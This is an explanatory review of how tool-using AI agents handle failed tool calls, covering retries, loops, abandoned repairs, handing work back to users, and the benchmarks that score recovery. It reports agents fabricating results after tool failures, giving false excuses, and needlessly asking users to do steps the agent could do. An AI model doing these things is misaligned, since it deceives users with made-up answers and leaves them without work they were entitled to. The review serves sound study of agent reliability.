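# How chat models fail and recover in interactive environments: repeated actions, refusals to repair, and work handed back to users

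## How a chat model acts through tools, and what it can do after a failure

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. By itself it only produces text, but developers also connect it to other software so that it can edit files, fill in a form on a website, play a game or change a customer's booking. Whatever the model acts on is its environment. A model that takes several such actions, reading the result of each before taking the next, is an agent.

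A step can fail because a service is overloaded, a login has expired, or a required value is missing. Some agents fix the problem and finish the task. Others keep sending the same request, end the conversation with the task unfinished, or ask the user to do something the agent could have done. On long tasks, some stop while there is still work to do. The software that connects a model to its tools allows only a few responses to a failure, and each is appropriate in some circumstances.

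### The agent loop

The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments. Software outside the model then runs the tool, because the model cannot run anything itself. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a request for the weather contains the tool name `get_weather`, an input with the city and the unit, and an identifier. The software sends back a result with the same identifier, some content ("15 degrees") and, if the tool failed, a flag named `is_error`.

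That software is the harness. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, uses the word for the layer that surrounds the model at runtime: it runs the tool calls, manages how much of the history the model reads, enforces safety rules and saves the session. The cycle itself is simple. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

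1. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's message.
2. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the call and its output to the prompt.
4. The harness queries the model again with the whole lengthened history, and the cycle goes on until the model writes a message without a tool call.

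In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A failed call and its error message therefore remain in the prompt, unless the history grows too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. A run's trace is the full record of its messages, calls, results and outcome.

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, and then reports that they pass. Anthropic counts each of these four steps as a turn. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message as a single turn. Bolin's definition is more useful for studying failures because a turn then ends when control returns to the user.

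Answering in prose without a tool call is an action like any other, and after a failure it is often the most consequential one available because it ends the turn. In the basic loop, nothing checks whether the work is complete, so the harness treats it as finished when a message has no tool call. Bui calls this "implicit completion". A message that reads "I'll log in and try again" but has no tool call attached ends the turn just as "Done" does.

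Harnesses differ in how readily they let a run end this way. If the model replies with text after a failed tool call, the harness in OpenDev, Bui's open-source coding agent, adds a hint about the error to the history and queries the model again, up to three times. It also ends a run when the model calls a completion tool or when the number of rounds reaches a limit. OpenAI's kit for building agents likewise raises an error once a run exceeds its maximum number of rounds, while Anthropic's kit has no limit on rounds or spending unless the developer sets one. Any count of how often a model gives up therefore describes the model and its harness together.

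### The decision step and four kinds of error

A failed call does not interrupt the loop. As Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, point out, the failure reaches the model only as text inside the history. They call the first request to the model that contains the failed result the decision step. At that point the model can send the same call again, send it with different arguments, call some other tool, or answer in text. (Their experiments show that the place where the error text appears in the conversation can by itself change which of these happens.)

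All this assumes an explicit failure, which the tool reports with an error message. In a silent failure, the tool seems to succeed but returns wrong or missing content, so the model has to notice the problem before it can respond.

Recovery also depends on the harness passing the error message to the model, which doesn't always happen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, separates protocol errors, which concern the structure of the request, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Its specification says that client software should show the model tool execution errors and may show it protocol errors. An earlier version left it unclear which category invalid arguments belonged to. The MCP proposal that clarified this describes a resulting failure in Cursor, a code editor, in which the model sent a date in the past, the software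 withheld the explanation, and the model made the same request three times. The fault lay in the harness, although someone reading the trace would see a model stuck on a bad call.

Once the model can see the error, the right response depends on the kind of error. Woo and colleagues divide errors into four kinds.

| Kind | Typical case | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | a dropped connection, a rate limit | repeat the same call |
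| Fixable | an error message that names the value to change | correct the call and send it again |
| Unrecoverable | a refusal of permission | stop calling and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | a missing file, a command that exits with an error code | investigate: the answer may be another path, another command or a report |

### One ticket, four failures

Suppose a user asks an agent to file a support ticket. The agent has already logged in with a username and password the user gave it earlier in the conversation. Its tools include `create_ticket` and `ticket_login`. Both names come from *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, in which Xu and Wu (2026) deliberately made tool calls fail and recorded what five OpenAI models did next. The failures that follow here are a hypothetical example.

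The first attempt fails because of a rate limit, which means the service has received too many requests. The call itself is valid, so the agent should wait for the time the service specifies and then send it again unchanged. Some agents can't wait because their tools include neither a clock nor a timer. In Xu and Wu's version of this failure, an immediate retry succeeds, and it cannot create a second ticket because the rejected call never reached the service.

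The second attempt returns an error because the required field `priority` is missing. This time, repeating the call unchanged would be useless, so the agent should fill in the field. If the user has already called the problem urgent, the agent can take the value from the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude normally makes two or three corrected attempts before apologising to the user.

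In Xu and Wu's scenario, the login has expired by the third attempt, and the call returns the error "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." Repeating the call or editing its arguments will not help, because the agent must first log in again. It has to call `ticket_login` with the credentials it used before, and then call `create_ticket` again.

This case is hard to place in the table. Woo and colleagues' rules for sorting error messages classify "Unauthorized" as unrecoverable. That is correct for an agent that lacks a login tool or a password, but this agent can fix the failure. Classifying an error therefore requires knowing what tools and information the agent has, as well as what the error message says.

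The expired login is also where all three of the bad responses are plainly bad:

- The agent sends `create_ticket` again with the same arguments, gets the same rejection, and sends it again. When an action, or a cycle of actions, brings no new information and no progress, repeating it is a *loop*.
- The agent writes that it could not create the ticket because the session has expired. That is true and clearly put, and there is still no ticket. This is *ending without a repair*: closing the turn after a failed tool call although the agent's own tools could have fixed it.
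- The agent writes "Please sign in to the ticket system and let me know when you're done." This is *handing work back*: leaving to the user a step that the agent could have done with its own tools and information.

Refusing to repair and handing work back overlap, since an agent that asks the user to sign in also leaves the failed call unrepaired. Xu and Wu found many messages in which GPT-6 Astra asked users to reconnect or sign in even though the login tool was on its list. An agent can also hand work back when nothing has failed, for example by asking for a file's location when it could search for the file. Both definitions depend on what the agent could have done, so a reader can't apply them from the final message alone.

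Finally the agent logs in and tries again, but the service refuses because this account may not open tickets in this queue. The HTTP status code for an expired login is 401, and the code for this refusal is 403. According to MDN's *401 Unauthorized*, a 403 means that the credentials are valid but do not carry the permission. MDN's *403 Forbidden* adds that logging in again makes no difference and that an unchanged request will fail the same way. The agent should stop and tell the user what the service refused. "I could not create the ticket because..." is now the correct response, although it was a failure one step earlier, before the agent had logged in.

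Real services don't always follow the web standard. In Xu and Wu's missing-permission scenarios, a fresh login restores access, so their scoring counts an agent that stops there as having failed to repair the problem. They acknowledge that stopping follows the standard's guidance for such a refusal, and the same is true of a rate limit. A high rate of unrepaired endings on those two failures is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the model than a high rate on expired logins.

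### When a retry, a stop or a question is right

Whether an agent should retry a failed call depends partly on how often that call has already failed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests agents on two failures that both begin with a 503, the code for an unavailable service. In one, the service soon recovers, and the agent should try again. In the other, the outage lasts, and the agent should stop and report it. The agent finds out which failure it faces by retrying, so each identical failure makes the next retry harder to justify. How many retries to allow is a matter of engineering judgement. When three of the latest twenty calls are identical, OpenDev's harness refuses to run the call and inserts a warning.

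Retries can also do damage. Suppose that `create_ticket` had timed out. The agent could not tell from the timeout whether the service had created the ticket and lost the reply or had never acted on the request. In Li's simulated ticket service, every successful call creates a new ticket, so retrying without checking may file a second one. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) write in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that if the first action went through, "retry is not a correction; it is a duplication." The agent should check whether the ticket exists and file again only if it doesn't. Li's service lists recent tickets immediately, but its search tool lags by two minutes, so an agent that searches too soon will find nothing and file a duplicate.

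Checking whether a request took effect is not always enough either, because the original request may still be on its way. Li proves that in this case no amount of checking makes it safe to resend unless the delay has a known limit. The proof compares a case where the request has been lost with one where it will take effect later. Until it does, every check gives the same result in both cases. A policy that guarantees the ticket is filed in the first case must eventually resend the request, and if the delay in the second case is long enough, it will resend there too and create two tickets. An idempotency key, a label sent with the request, prevents this by letting the service recognise a repeat and carry out the request only once. Li's ticket service does not accept one by default, so an agent can only wait or tell a person that the outcome is uncertain. Because of the same risk of duplicates,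 Woo and colleagues advise repeating a call after a transient error only when a repeat is safe.

Developers do not entirely agree on when to stop. In Anthropic's documentation a weather tool returns a server error, and the sample reply apologises and suggests that the user try again later. Looking up the weather changes nothing, so a retry would be harmless, and Bui's harness would not have accepted that reply straight away: it would have added a hint and queried the model again. The wording of the error, that the service is "not available", does not settle which is better. Woo and colleagues treat such a message as ambiguous, because services use the phrase for temporary and permanent faults alike. (If the harness had already retried behind the scenes, the apology would be reasonable.)

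Continuing after a failure can serve the user much worse than stopping promptly and reporting the problem. Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent on six small tasks in which a data service refused access. Without added guidance, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests per run with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with the larger Qwen3-32B. In two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B, it still wrote a results file and must have made up the contents.

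An agent is right to ask a question when the user has something it lacks. If nobody has mentioned how urgent the ticket is and no tool can supply the answer, asking for the priority is better than guessing. If the agent never had a password, asking the user to log in isn't handing work back. A question in plain prose ends the turn, whereas Anthropic's kit includes a tool, `AskUserQuestion`, that makes the question another tool call, so the agent can continue once the answer arrives. Even a justified question can delay the work. In Li's simulation, the human operator takes 15 minutes to reply, and in one version of the test never replies.

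## How failure and recovery are observed and scored

Suppose three agents each complete 60 of 100 support tickets. On the other 40, one agent resends the rejected call until the harness cuts it off, another reports the error and stops, and another asks the user to sign in. All three have a success rate of 60%, but their failures affect people very differently. Looping runs up the bill, a plain report at least tells the user what happened, and a request to sign in takes up the user's time. A developer would also fix each problem differently. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* that success rates reveal little about how or why an agent succeeded.

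A success rate doesn't show how often agents recover from problems. An agent that logs in again after its session expires gets the same score as one whose session never expired. To measure recovery, researchers have to divide the number of runs in which the agent recovered by the number in which something went wrong, and an ordinary test doesn't control the second number.

### Coding traces against a list of failure types

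The most direct way to observe failure is to read the traces and label what went wrong. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 failure types for this purpose. Six expert annotators studied seven systems in which several models work together, on more than 200 tasks, and refined the list by repeatedly checking how well they agreed. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that it is based on over 1,600 traces. The types fall into three groups: system design faults, such as repeating a step or not knowing when to stop; communication faults, such as not asking for clarification; and checking faults, such as stopping too soon or wrongly confirming success.

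The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If annotators agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The correction matters when one label dominates. Two annotators who each mark 90% of traces as fine, at random, will agree 82% of the time and have a kappa of zero. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but these annotators had worked through the definitions together, and a newcomer or a model applying the same list may do worse.

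*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses MAST to annotate 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations. The traces come from an agent that diagnoses outages, run with three different models. Recall measures how much of the correct diagnosis the agent's answer contained.

| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure types per failed trace |
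|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The labels reveal patterns that recall alone does not. Kimi-K2 had high rates of both premature termination and not knowing when to stop. Step repetition was mostly harmless. It appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's *successful* runs, and Sebin and colleagues explain that an agent may query the same metric several times to see whether a fix has worked. Such a query brings new information, so it isn't a loop, and treating MAST's repetition label as a count of loops will overstate how often agents loop.

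I̶t is harder to say which failures are fatal.

 

Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, with a 52% increase in Gemini-3-Flash's failed traces over its successful ones, yet their closing list includes it among the failures from which agents can recover. Both can be true if incorrect verification is common in all runs but more common in failed ones. The comparison shows only an association, however. A difficult outage may cause both the incorrect verification and the wrong diagnosis, and a longer trace has more places where a label could apply.

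A list of failure types also limits what coders can find. Sebin and colleagues include a type for failing to ask for clarification, but none for asking the user to do the agent's own work. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues classify failures by the ability the agent lacked. They analysed about 10,000 traces from seven models on four benchmarks and sorted the failures into those of planning and acting, of monitoring, and of judging the outcome. They then linked each type to skills such as self-correction and keeping track of state. This gives developers a better idea of what to train, but it makes coding harder because the coder has to infer a missing ability from visible behaviour.

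Gao and colleagues avoid some of that inference by labeling actions whether or not they are failures. Their scheme has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, and 120 fine categories. Two coders reached a kappa of 0.87 on the broad actions and 0.72 on the level below. But they coded only 20 sentences in that test, all from papers describing agents, so the result is weak evidence of how well coders would agree on long, messy traces.

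Traces can mislead careful readers as well. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes a run in which a stray formatting marker became part of a tool's name

 and the harness rejected the call. The model, gpt-oss-120b, could not see the marker, took the error for its own mistake, retried without success and gave up reading the file it wanted. Only the raw output, which the 2026 paper prints beside the trace, shows that the model had not simply misused the tool.

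Ending without a repair and handing work back are also difficult to score because their definitions depend on what the agent could have done. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long-term personal assistants, had human reviewers check every failure label that a model proposed. Of the failures, 21.3% were failures to take or adjust an available action. For some cases, the researchers also went back to the saved state and ran the tools the agent had neglected. This confirmed that the alternative had existed in 15 cases across four systems.

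### Breaking a tool on purpose

Different models naturally fail at different points, which makes their recoveries hard to compare. In fault injection, the tester makes a tool fail at a chosen step and so knows what went wrong, when, and in how many runs. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test environment with real files, databases and shell commands. Each task specifies the tool and part of the argument that will trigger the fault, and includes a designed alternative route to the goal. If an agent stops after the fault, the tester therefore knows that it left an available repair undone. With ordinary traces, a reader would have to argue in each case that a repair was possible.

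Replay makes the comparison tighter. In Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, the procedure has up to three runs:

1. The agent does the task with working tools, and the software records every response.
2. The agent starts again and receives the recorded responses, except for one that the software has altered. If the agent then makes a call that is not in the recording, the call goes to the live tool.
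3. The developer adds a possible fix and runs the agent against the identical fault.

Adding automatic retries to a Llama model, the weakest of five configurations, raised the number of timeout scenarios it passed from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. Because the fault stayed the same, the developer can attribute the improvement to the retries with some confidence. Retries did little for outdated data.

However, agents that face the same fault may not have the same evidence about it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with an airline tool that reports a successful change but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101 runs, it never saw any evidence against the report, and in 27 it saw the unchanged reservation only after it had relied on the report. Only the remaining 17 runs support the conclusion that the agent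 ignored evidence. The other 84 are failures to check in time, which need a different fix.

He and colleagues also tested a model on a task with an injected fault only if that model had first solved the task with working tools. This prevents a model's general weakness from being counted as a failure to recover, but it gives each model a somewhat different set of tasks. Developers can't use injected faults to estimate how often those faults happen in practice, because the tester chose their frequency.

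### Freezing the history

A snapshot isolates a single decision. The tester writes a conversation in which something has already failed, gives it to the model and records the model's next action. Because the failure doesn't have to arise in a live run, the tester can put several identical failures into the history and compare the model's behavior after one failure and after five. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) also uses snapshots, stopping an agent just before a likely hallucination.

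*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) creates its failed calls by damaging correct ones in a fixed way, for example by dropping a required argument, making a tool's name plural or writing a date as a person would. It argues against using each model's own mistakes because larger models make rarer and harder ones, so each model would face a different test. With the damaged calls, every model gets byte-for-byte the same text. The versions of an item differ only in whether and how the failed attempt appears in the history, so a change in the next action must come from that difference.

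Snapshots are less realistic because the model may be responding to a mistake it never made. A snapshot also ends after one action, so an agent that would repeat the call once and then correct it looks the same as an agent at the start of a long loop. Measuring recovery requires an environment that keeps responding after each action.

### Simulated users

A test that studies questions and handed-back work also needs someone to answer the agent. In tau-bench, a widely used family of tests, the agent works in customer service, with tools that change a database and a policy it must follow. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer, using private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The two talk until the request is settled or the conversation ends without a resolution. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the final database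 matches the single correct outcome and its messages contain the required information. The original version has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

This scoring checks the result and mostly ignores how the agent reached it, so an agent can ask the user three needless questions and still pass. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the simulated user also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. In these tasks the agent often has to ask the user to act, so a raw count of such requests would be a poor measure of handing work back.

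In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were unsolvable or had no single right answer. In some, the instructions don't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the one in the reference solution. On six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8% in the Japanese version, compared with 27.8% in the unrepaired English one.

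The simulated user can also distort the results. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model playing the user. The average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and on retail tasks alone from 58.8% to 88.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions. The most common breach was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the pass rate, but in successful conversations it led the agent to make about one fewer tool call and ask 0.26 fewer questions. The number of questions an agent asks in such a test therefore depends partly on the simulator.

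Other studies look more reassuring, partly because they measure different things. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports a simulator error that could have prevented success in only 4 of 194 conversations. That category is much narrower than any breach of instructions. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), changing the simulator gave a standard deviation of 2.2 points in the agent's score on individual tasks. Jain and Sandhu's seven averages have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the gap between the two results is smaller than the gap between 2.2 and 15.2. Simulator errors can also raise or lower a score, and *SEATauBench* (2026) labels mistakes that wrongly help the agent separately from those that hinder it.

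As agents improve, faults in the test account for a larger share of the remaining failures. A model judge attributed 36 of GLM-5.2's 63 failed trials on the Japanese retail tasks to the simulated user and 23 to the agent. Yano and colleagues suspect that their simulated user follows its guidelines less closely in Japanese.

One countermeasure is to check each simulated user message before the agent reads it. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), one model call looks for eleven kinds of defect, such as invented facts, and another rewrites any message that has one. After rewriting, a separate set of fixed rules detected 41.2% fewer defects, and human judges preferred the new message in 63.3% of 120 pairs, a modest gain over the 50% expected by chance. ToolTurns also gives agents separate tools for asking the user a question and for finishing, which makes questions easy to tell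 from final answers in the trace.

A stronger check on simulated users is to replace them with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did this on tau-bench's 165 tasks, keeping the agent and scoring the same, and found that people and simulators behave differently.

### Logs of real use

Only logs of real use can show how often each failure happens outside tests. Mazumder and Lia mention two commercial products, LangSmith and Langfuse, that record production traces for later inspection. Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code, are another source. Real users also abandon tasks, change their minds and fix things themselves, which simulators imitate poorly if at all.

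A log doesn't show what the agent should have done. If an agent gives up after a server error, the log doesn't show whether another attempt would have worked. If a user signs in at the agent's request, a researcher needs to know whether the agent had a login tool and a password to judge whether it could have signed in itself. A developer can use the log to form a hypothesis, then test it by injecting the same fault.

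### Model judges, chance and scoring rules

People cannot read thousands of long traces, so most large studies use a language model as the judge. These judges are better at checking final answers than at finding where a run went wrong. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a judge that compared final answers with specific criteria matched the majority of three experts 97.1% of the time. *TRAIL* (2025) collected 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors, and the best model of the time reached only 11% accuracy. Models have improved greatly since, but He and colleagues (2026) found that automated analysis still could not reliably find the step where an agent first relied on a false result, even when it could detect that the agent had done so.

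Model judges also overlook failures. After a model had labelled the traces in *MASIF* (2026), two people audited 45 of them and found 21 more failures. Only five of the 21 were caught by both auditors, so the human reading was hardly complete either. Agreement between judge and human also depends on the choice of labels. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), kappa was 0.47 with three labels and 0.69 with two.

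Some reported agreement does not show that a judge's labels are correct. The judge in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) labelled more than 3,600 failed traces with a kappa of 0.928, but this figure compares the judge with itself on repeated runs, and a judge can make the same mistake every time. When *MAESTRO* (2026) gave the same failures to several judge models, they disagreed about the causes, although they saw only the final response and the correct answer.

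Even with a perfect judge, chance makes it hard to tell whether a fault changed the outcome of a run. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a run that ends differently after a fault might have done so anyway. He and colleagues repeated the same fault with the same model and found that in 11 of 89 groups of runs, the agent saw the contrary evidence at a different stage or not at all.

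Repeated runs show this variation. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in eight attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ and every time with probability *p*⁸. At *p* = 0.5, these are 99.6% and 0.4%. On the accounting tasks of Benchek and colleagues, the best model solved 21.5% at least once in eight attempts, and no model solved more than 2.6% all eight times.

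A test's rules can also encourage or discourage stopping. Tau-bench's software treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried up to three times and then left the trial out of the score. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted empty replies and malformed tool calls as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. In the accounting benchmark, an agent that submits nothing scores zero, and the harness shows it the remaining budget at every step. A second harness for the same tasks blocks any exact repeat of an earlier call, so the simplest kind of loop can't develop there.

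Evaluations disagree even on how to score an agent's response to being denied permission. AgentCheck passes an agent that reports the denial and doesn't attempt a workaround, whereas Xu and Wu count the same response as a failure to repair.

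## Whether the model notices that something went wrong

A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that overlooks a failure from one that notices it but can't work around it. Kraishan therefore scored four stages separately: whether the agent treated the faulty result as a problem, whether it changed its plan, whether it recovered, and whether it kept calling the same tool.

### One fault per run

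The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which a user makes several requests in turn and the agent acts on simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. Kraishan injected one fault into each faulted run. Three kinds of fault were explicit: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. The fourth kind was silent, meaning the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing.

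The six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and an instruct model from the same family, which answers directly. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Every model attempted each task twice under each fault and twice with no fault. A second round for the Claude pair, with one line added to the prompt, brought the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan left out 226 of them because the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

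An agent changed its plan if its next action used another tool or other arguments. It recovered if every field of the final environment matched the state that the same model had reached without a fault. Comparing a model with itself means that a model too weak for a task doesn't count as failing to recover from the fault. (Many agents called the same tool three or more times in a row, but rarely with identical arguments.)

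A judge model scored noticing by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether there had been a fault. Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had labelled, which gives the kappa of 0.69 mentioned earlier. That is good enough for comparing large groups of trials, though it rests on one human coder. The judge depends on what the agent writes, so an agent that detects a wrong value and works around it without mentioning it counts as not noticing.

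### Why the fault-free runs matter

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to 91.3% of the explicit failures. The rates were almost identical for the three kinds, although one calls for a retry, another for a new plan and the third for a corrected argument.

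Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with silent failures, but they also did so in 26.8% of fault-free trials (top row), where the call in question had worked. Some of the reports after a wrong value would therefore have occurred anyway. If false alarms are equally common on corrupted results, agents caught the corruption itself in about (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268), or 44%, of trials. The same rough correction gives 88% for explicit failures.

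Agents miss some wrong values because nothing shows that they are wrong. An agent could catch a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity, but an account balance that is 30% too low looks like any other balance unless something earlier in the conversation contradicts it.

The second column should also be compared with fault-free runs, which matched each other only 63.3% of the time. Recovery was about 60% or lower for every fault, but only the missing tool lowered it clearly below that baseline. The baseline ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking to 41.7% for three of the other models. It also depends on the task. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), which tests agents on mathematical problems with a single final answer, three repeated runs gave the same outcome in 57 of 60 cases.

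The 60.4% for silent failures is based only on the state of the environment, so it misses some errors. For example, if an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, the state of the environment is still correct.

Kraishan's data don't show that noticing a problem leads to recovery. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. This comparison is misleading because agents nearly always notice a missing tool but often can't replace it, and they often miss a wrong value that doesn't harm the final state. Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed. When the analysis also compared each model only with itself, the ratio fell to 1.29, a difference from equal odds that could be due to chance.

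### Reasoning models

Reasoning models treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their instruct counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, well within the margin of error. The Qwen pair accounts for much of the pattern: its reasoning model noticed problems 16.6 points less often and changed its next action 17.8 points more often. The pair that includes DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret because that model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

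Kraishan suggests that extra deliberation helps a model think of another action more than it helps the model check a value. Another possible explanation is that the scoring misses private reasoning. A reasoning model that works out the problem privately and then sends a better call would score as having changed its plan without noticing anything.

Reasoning looks more helpful in studies that score the final answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, removing written reasoning raised the share of runs that ended in a fabricated answer from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted false answers in web search results. The largest Qwen3 model they tested repeated the false answer in 75.7% of cases, compared with 57.7% for its thinking version. Qwen3 is also the model family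 in which Kraishan found the largest drop in noticing. Reasoning seems to keep some bad values out of answers, even if the agent mentions fewer of them while working.

### Failures that last and failures that pass

Kraishan's silent fault affected only one call. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark that also varies how long a failure lasts. A transient fault affects the first call to a tool, and a permanent one affects every call. Either kind can be explicit or silent (ToolMaze's term is "implicit").

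The researchers designed each task as a graph of tool calls before writing the user's request, so they know every valid route through it. A quarter of the 400 tasks have only one route, and the rest include substitute tools or substitute sequences of calls. Each task has one fault-free version and four faulty ones, which makes 2,000 instances in total. An agent recovers if it retries after a transient fault, takes another route around a permanent one, or stops when no route is left. The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent met the fault.

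| Average recovery rate, nine models | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The gap in recovery between explicit and silent failures is 53.75 points for transient faults and 20.54 for permanent ones. The second gap is smaller mainly because recovery from explicit permanent faults is already poor, so it cannot drop as far when the fault is silent.

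These rates come from runs with a prompt that warned of tool failures. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of fault-free tasks but only 5.75% of those with a transient silent fault. The warning raised its completion rate on the faulty tasks to 27.75%, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.75% to 43.25%. The warning prompt states that tools may return unexpected data and includes instructions to look for missing fields and unreasonable values, and to stop and report when nothing else works. Permission to stop can't explain the gain on transient faults, because the right response to those is to retry. Much of the original failure therefore came from the models not checking what the tools returned.

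In Kraishan's tests, a shorter instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected made no difference, and the two Claude models still noticed about 60% of silent failures. ToolMaze's prompt is more specific, and many of the corrupted results in ToolMaze, such as impossible physical values or contradictory dates, are easier to recognise.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 points, while the recovery rate rose by only 4.88. The exact ratio is unreliable because the models were few and came from several developers, but recovery clearly improved less with size than general ability did.

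Other benchmarks also show that faulty tools hurt performance. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks with a mixture of explicit and silent failures, and 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set scored lower than with working tools. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tracked the returned values and found that, after a silent failure, agents put the bad value into a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. They never did this with an explicit error message, although they sometimes kept searching for tools that needed the failed tool's output.

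### Invented values

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, looked at what a model tells the user when it has nothing to report. In each of 1,024 test items, the user asks for a value that only a tool can supply, such as an account balance. The harness forces a tool call, and every call returns something unusable. If the balance comes back as "#Zx!!", the model can give four kinds of answer:

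- An honest report says that the service returned an unreadable value.
- An unfaithful refusal gives a false excuse, such as having no access to account balances.
- A hedged answer passes on a value with a warning.
- A fabrication states a value as fact, whether the model made it up or copied the garbage.

The main analysis covers 688 items in which the tool claimed to offer the requested value. When prompted to base its answer on the tool's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated an answer or gave a false excuse in 14.1% of cases. The rate was zero when the tool reported a timeout or server error. When the tool reported success, the rate ranged from 3.5% for truncated data to 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]". The 45.3% figure may overstate the harm, since giving a balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as fabrication but would mislead few people. Across all conditions, only one of 5,111 responses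 contained hedging.

The rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer and included instructions on when to choose `FAILED`. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a failure status to report, helped much less. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering. But retrieval fails in every benchmark item, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the added instruction would make a model reject a good result.

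On longer tasks, an error message is a less reliable protection. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, between 6% and 26% of faulted runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, depending on the model. Partial data led to the most fabrication, at 38.3%. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. But 15.3% of runs in which the system had refused permission also ended in fabrication. These agents had several steps and other tools, which gave them more material for a wrong answer than a model with one tool and one question has.

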